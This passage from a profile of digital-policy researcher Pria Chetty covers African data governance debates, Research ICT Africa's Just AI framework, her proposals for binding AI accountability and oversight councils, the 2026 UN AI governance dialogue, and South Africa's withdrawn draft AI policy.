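Kojo Boakye, who runs public policy for Africa at Meta, the owner of Facebook, warned against over-regulation. He cited the Italian politician Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy and said over-regulation was part of the reason Europe had fallen behind other regions. He wanted African countries to harmonise their laws so that companies could operate across borders, and he thought the Data Policy Framework could help. He also said that some governments enforced data protection law partly to raise revenue. Meta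 has an interest in lighter rules, though small African companies would also gain from fewer sets of laws to follow. Sierra Leone's communications minister, Salima Bah, answered that small countries sometimes turned to harsh measures because they saw no other way to get large technology companies to negotiate.

Chetty agreed with Boakye that fragmented laws were a problem, but did not respond directly to his warning about over-regulation. She closed by suggesting ways to make existing rules work. Regulators could improve how they handle complaints, and competition and information regulators could cooperate to close gaps between their powers. If a platform used personal data to shut out a smaller rival, for example, each regulator might see only part of the problem.

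### The foresight paper

Chetty also told the panel that it was in some ways unfair to expect policy to keep up with innovation. She took up this problem in a paper that RIA lists as "Anticipating the Future, Shaping the Present: A Foresight Approach for African Data Governance". Foresight is a set of methods for preparing for several possible futures. The paper seems to have developed from an abstract with a different title, which the Africa Foresight Network had selected for a series of working papers.

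According to Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty selected for Africa Foresight Network initiative*, the paper explores how methods such as scenario planning and regulatory sandboxes could make data governance more inclusive and better prepared for change. In scenario planning, officials describe several plausible futures and check how well a policy would work in each. A health ministry might ask whether its rules for sharing clinic data would still protect patients if software became much better at identifying people from anonymous records. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a few organisations try something new under supervision for a limited time, often under relaxed rules, before deciding on permanent rules.

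This goes further than Chetty's view in 2021 that law could only follow innovation. Foresight lets lawmakers prepare for more than one outcome without having to predict what comes next. A sandbox would also meet part of Ndemo's objection, because people could see what the data was useful for before the final rules were written. But it needs a regulator with the staff and legal powers to supervise the trial, and Chetty had told the panel that many African regulators were short of both.

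## Leadership of Research ICT Africa and work on AI governance

Chetty complained to the 2025 panel that policymakers paid too little attention to users. RIA, which she was about to lead, had been studying them for years. Its After Access surveys cover how people in different African countries get online, what they can afford and how they use digital services. Such surveys can show what coverage figures miss. For example, a village with a new mobile tower counts as connected even if most people there can afford only enough data to send a few messages.

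Research ICT Africa has done policy research for 25 years, according to its *How do we move the CRASA Summit's commitment to collaborative regulation*. It has contributed to the African Union Data Policy Framework, the South African communications regulator's work on radio spectrum, and an inquiry into the country's digital markets. It now also covers AI, democracy and technology, and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments).

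### The succession from Alison Gillwald

In early February 2025, RIA's board announced that Chetty would succeed Alison Gillwald and named her Executive Director Designate. The two were to work side by side for six months, which would put the handover in early August, though the exact day is undocumented. Chetty was still the incoming director at the June panel, and RIA was calling her Executive Director by 7 August.

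In Research ICT Africa's *RIA welcomes Pria Chetty as Executive Director Designate*, Gillwald said that her successor "did not have to be a digital policy guru" but did have to be an "Africanist and a humanist". She also gave the appointment her "ringing endorsement" "as a member of the Research ICT Africa Board", a phrase that probably refers to Gillwald rather than Chetty, since the announcement is about the executive post. Gillwald planned to stay on as an adviser with the title of Distinguished Fellow.

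### The Just AI Framework of Inquiry

Chetty's main contribution to AI governance is the Just AI Framework of Inquiry, which she developed with Araba Sey, deputy executive director of Research ICT Africa. The organisation's *Grounding AI governance in justice* (2025) announced the framework's launch in October 2025, after three years of work on what it would mean to govern AI justly in Africa.

*RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, by Chetty and Sey, is a set of questions for policymakers, technologists and researchers, and has no legal force. It describes nine connected "inquiries" and names the subjects of four: structural inequality, data justice, democratic governance and environmental sustainability. The framework covers the whole AI value chain, from the minerals in the chips and the workers who label training data to the finished system's effects on people.

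This differs from the usual fairness tests and ethics checklists. For example, a welfare agency might use software that checks each grant applicant's bank records and refuses anyone whose income looks too high. A fairness test examines the software's decisions. An auditor might take 1,000 eligible women and 1,000 eligible men, find that the software wrongly refused 50 in each group, and conclude that it treated the sexes equally. With an ethics checklist, the auditor would check the agency's procedures, such as whether it had published a privacy notice and put someone in charge of the system. The agency could pass both tests and still wrongly turn away many people.

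Chetty and Sey's summary doesn't include a worked case, but an inquiry into structural inequality would presumably begin with people missing from the auditor's figures, such as those with no smartphone to apply on. It might also find that the software counts a loan from a relative as income, an error that mostly hurts people poor enough to need such loans. Data justice would concern whether applicants had any real choice about opening their bank records, and whether the supplier could use those records to sell them something. Democratic governance would concern who approved the system and who could stop it. Environmental sustainability probably matters little for a simple income check, but a large AI model can use a lot of electricity and water.

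RIA's researchers argue that narrower tests leave out the most important questions. In *Beyond fairness*, Ijasan (2026) writes that governance frameworks developed elsewhere may address certain technical risks but do not adequately address development, access and power. Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* (2026), a report on RIA's Just AI conference in March 2026, says that Just AI "cannot be a checklist of principles appended to existing ICT policy".

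A regulator could certainly use the framework's inquiries to decide what to ask the welfare agency. Reaching a decision would be harder, because the summary doesn't rank the inquiries or explain how to weigh one against another. For example, the software might pay most applicants within a day, where clerks used to take a month, but shut out everyone without a phone. One official could cite the framework to order the agency to accept paper applications as well, and another could cite it to order the agency to switch the software off.

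Chetty and Sey said the next phase would test the framework with policymakers, civil society and research partners. Some early applications are academic, including eighteen papers in Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings* that apply it to subjects such as biometrics, health data and labour. These papers may well improve the questions, but they can't show whether a regulator with few staff would reach consistent decisions. RIA also seems to regard the method as unfinished. In May 2026 it was still arguing that African AI governance needed "its own anticipatory evaluation methodology", a way to assess a system's likely effects in advance, and it promised to keep developing one.

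At the conference, Jonas Kgomo suggested a "redress clause", which would help where such an assessment fails. It would take effect once people could observe a harm. In the welfare example, it might oblige the agency to pay the grants it had wrongly refused and to correct the software. A regulator could apply the clause more easily than a forecast, but only after people had gone without the money.

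### The case for binding rules

Chetty moved from raising questions to making legal proposals in *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*, an essay dated 2 July 2026 and part of a package that RIA prepared for a United Nations meeting on AI. Chetty (2026) argued that African governments had relied too long on advisory committees and symbolic consultations, and called for "binding accountability".

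Her most developed legal idea is to classify some uses of algorithms as "administrative action", the legal term for decisions that officials take under public powers. She gave welfare, policing and access to credit as examples. Those uses would then have to be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair.

In South Africa this would change the law less for welfare than for credit. The Constitution already gives people a right to lawful, reasonable and fair administrative action, and to written reasons when a decision harms their rights. A refused grant applicant can rely on these rights whether a clerk or a computer made the decision, though an explicit rule would remove any doubt. But a bank that refuses a loan is normally making a private commercial decision, which administrative law doesn't cover, so Chetty's proposal would extend the law considerably, and the essay doesn't explain how. A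 rejected borrower currently has a better argument under data protection law, through the kind of rule on automated decisions that Chetty presented in Harare in 2013.

She also endorsed two mechanisms that she attributed to African scholars and practitioners. "Citizen-led algorithmic oversight councils" would have legal authority to suspend a harmful system and order its redesign. Mandatory impact assessments would draw on the knowledge of affected communities and on African philosophies such as Ubuntu, which holds that people exist through their relationships with others.

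The councils are the boldest part of the essay, and Chetty called their powers "urgent and vital". She did not say who would choose the members, how much harm would justify a suspension or whether anyone could appeal. These details matter because suspending the welfare software could delay payments to the people the suspension was meant to protect, if the agency no longer had enough clerks to process applications by hand.

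Chetty also proposed that African countries build regional centres that rent out GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models, to reduce their dependence on foreign cloud companies. Under her proposals, communal data trusts would manage data as a shared resource, and communities would own the datasets in their languages and receive part of the benefits. She criticised "openwashing", in which technology companies use open-source licences to obtain local work without paying for it. She also called for common labour protections for African "algorithmic workers" and for policies to help women advance in AI.

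She proposed the Malabo Convention as a continental baseline for privacy and cybersecurity. This puts her openly at odds with Bitange Ndemo, who wanted to abandon the convention.

Chetty based the essay on a consensus that she said had emerged at the March conference. A consensus among people who attend a Just AI conference is fairly weak evidence that the wider public or a finance ministry would agree. The essay sets out an agenda but does not prove that the agenda would succeed. Chetty cited no figures on the harm that algorithms have done in Africa or on the cost of the computing centres.

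She also wanted to define AI safety by how fair and self-determined a system is for the people it affects, rather than by how secure it is for a technology company. The emphasis on fairness and self-determination is a useful corrective, but the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. A community could own a health chatbot and run it fairly, and its members could still be badly hurt if hackers stole their medical records.

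### An objection to the language of sovereignty

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, and the political theorist Scott Timcke examined several ideas Chetty relies on. In their Africa Is a Country article *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), they described eight ways of talking about AI in Africa and the limits of each. They did not mention Chetty or Just AI.

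They valued the anti-colonial view for drawing attention to mining, outsourced labour and foreign ownership. But it can make Africa look like a single victim, and hide the differences within the continent and the choices Africans make. Talk of sovereignty similarly risks assuming that the state will act in its people's interests. They also pointed out that a government can declare authority over AI while depending on foreign cloud services and imported models. They thought that Ubuntu, at its weakest, changes the vocabulary of AI ethics but not who controls infrastructure, capital or standards.

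Chetty's essay contains a partial answer. A council that can switch off a system has real power, and that power would belong to citizens rather than a ministry. Regional computing centres would also give African countries some of the material control that Nyamnjoh and Timcke say they lack, though the centres would probably still have to buy their chips abroad.

The essay is weaker on differences within Africa. Chetty wrote that the value of African data should serve "African people", but African people often have conflicting interests. A government could satisfy much of her case for sovereignty by training a surveillance system on local data, in local languages and on local machines, and then use it against its critics. Protection would have to come from her proposals on policing and oversight, which would work only if the councils were independent of the government.

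### Communications regulators in southern Africa

On 4 May 2026, Chetty and her colleague Kola Ijasan published an article on how to get evidence to regulators in time for them to use it. The article responded to a summit in Lilongwe, Malawi, where southern African communications regulators had adopted a voluntary declaration on working together. The declaration sets out six principles and seven areas of action.

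Chetty and Ijasan approved of the principles but found three gaps. The declaration endorses "evidence-based regulation" without specifying who will produce the evidence or when. It treats high prices, expensive devices and concentrated markets as part of a general goal of inclusion, although regulators could tackle them directly. It recognises researchers as partners but sets up no permanent channel for their work to reach regulators.

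They proposed regular contact between researchers and regulators, shared datasets, joint working groups and regional guidelines on making research usable. To lower prices, they favoured changes to the market. For example, if a large operator had to rent network capacity to smaller ones on fair terms, a community network could offer a cheaper service in the village with the new tower.

This article has a firmer empirical basis than the July essay, which doesn't quite meet the standard Chetty and Ijasan set here: "Regulation without evidence is guesswork." They cited After Access findings that connectivity has improved while meaningful use remains "shallow and unequal", but gave no figures. RIA has an interest in the outcome because it produces the kind of research it wants regulators to use. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and regulators without their own survey teams would have to get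 the evidence from somebody.

### The United Nations dialogue

The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Chetty told the meeting that the current approach to governing AI deepens inequality and extracts value from people and countries that get little benefit or control in return. According to Research ICT Africa's *Embedding justice* (2026), she made four recommendations:

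- Governments should adopt Just AI, grounded in international human rights law, as a common set of norms.
- They should recognise that they cannot govern AI separately from data.
- All countries should have the resources and skills to help create AI systems and not just consume them.
- There should be a global roadmap for AI governance with a sequence of steps and measurable results, endorsed by governments and other interested groups.

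The recommendation on data follows most directly from her earlier work. For example, a law might promise a language community a share of the income from a translation system, but that promise means little unless another rule settles who owns the recordings used to train the system. RIA considered the roadmap the most concrete of the four recommendations, although its account gives no targets or deadlines. To support the roadmap, Chetty drew on the Just AI framework and on existing UN commitments, including the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. These commitments give her a political argument because governments have already accepted them, but they are not evidence that a roadmap would work.

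The diplomats who chaired the meeting reported some agreement on her third point. In the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they noted that gaps in computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and that countries need capacity as well as access. Many participants probably made the same argument, so the agreement is hard to attribute to Chetty's statement.

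The second session of the UN dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. On 18 September Chetty published "A pivotal moment for AI for all", on how Research ICT Africa would focus its research and engagement for the dialogue. "Policy levers for AI futures" followed ten days later. It covers labour, power and the public interest in Africa, and Research ICT Africa lists it under digital labour and the London School of Economics. The July essay had already raised labour protections in one sentence.

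### Outside appointments

Chetty holds several outside posts, and most of their starting dates are undocumented. Research ICT Africa lists her as a commissioner of the UN's AI for Good Global Commission and a member of the Global Council of the International Fund for Public Interest Media, which supports independent journalism. She also co-chairs a working group on "context-driven infrastructure" at MAP-AI. MAP-AI was one of five civil society coalitions that jointly wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) on the Geneva meeting.

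RIA has given two descriptions of Chetty's role at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large technology companies. In a news headline of 2 April 2026, RIA announced that she had joined the expert advisory group for an initiative called "Shaping Economic Futures in the AI Era". Its profile of her lists her as a member of the Labour and Economy Steering Committee. These could be separate posts or two names for the same one.

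She has also written about digital partnerships between Africa and India for a collection published by the Centre for Social and Economic Progress and the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

South Africa still has no national AI policy. The government published a draft on 10 April 2026 for two months of public comment. News24 then discovered that some academic journals in the draft's reference list did not exist. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April and said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the document (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributed the false references to AI hallucination, the tendency of AI models to generate plausible but false information. Cabinet approved the withdrawal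 in June, and it became official on 12 June.

It is unclear whether Chetty commented publicly on the draft or its withdrawal. Her July essay, published less than three weeks after the official notice, mentions neither. RIA is linked to the government's AI work through Gillwald, who had joined the country's AI advisory panel by early August.

The new draft should reach cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised, and the public can comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In November, the officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief its members. Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, reported that MPs were considering a dedicated AI Act. An Act would matter more than the policy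 for Chetty's oversight councils, because a policy cannot give anyone the legal power to suspend a system.
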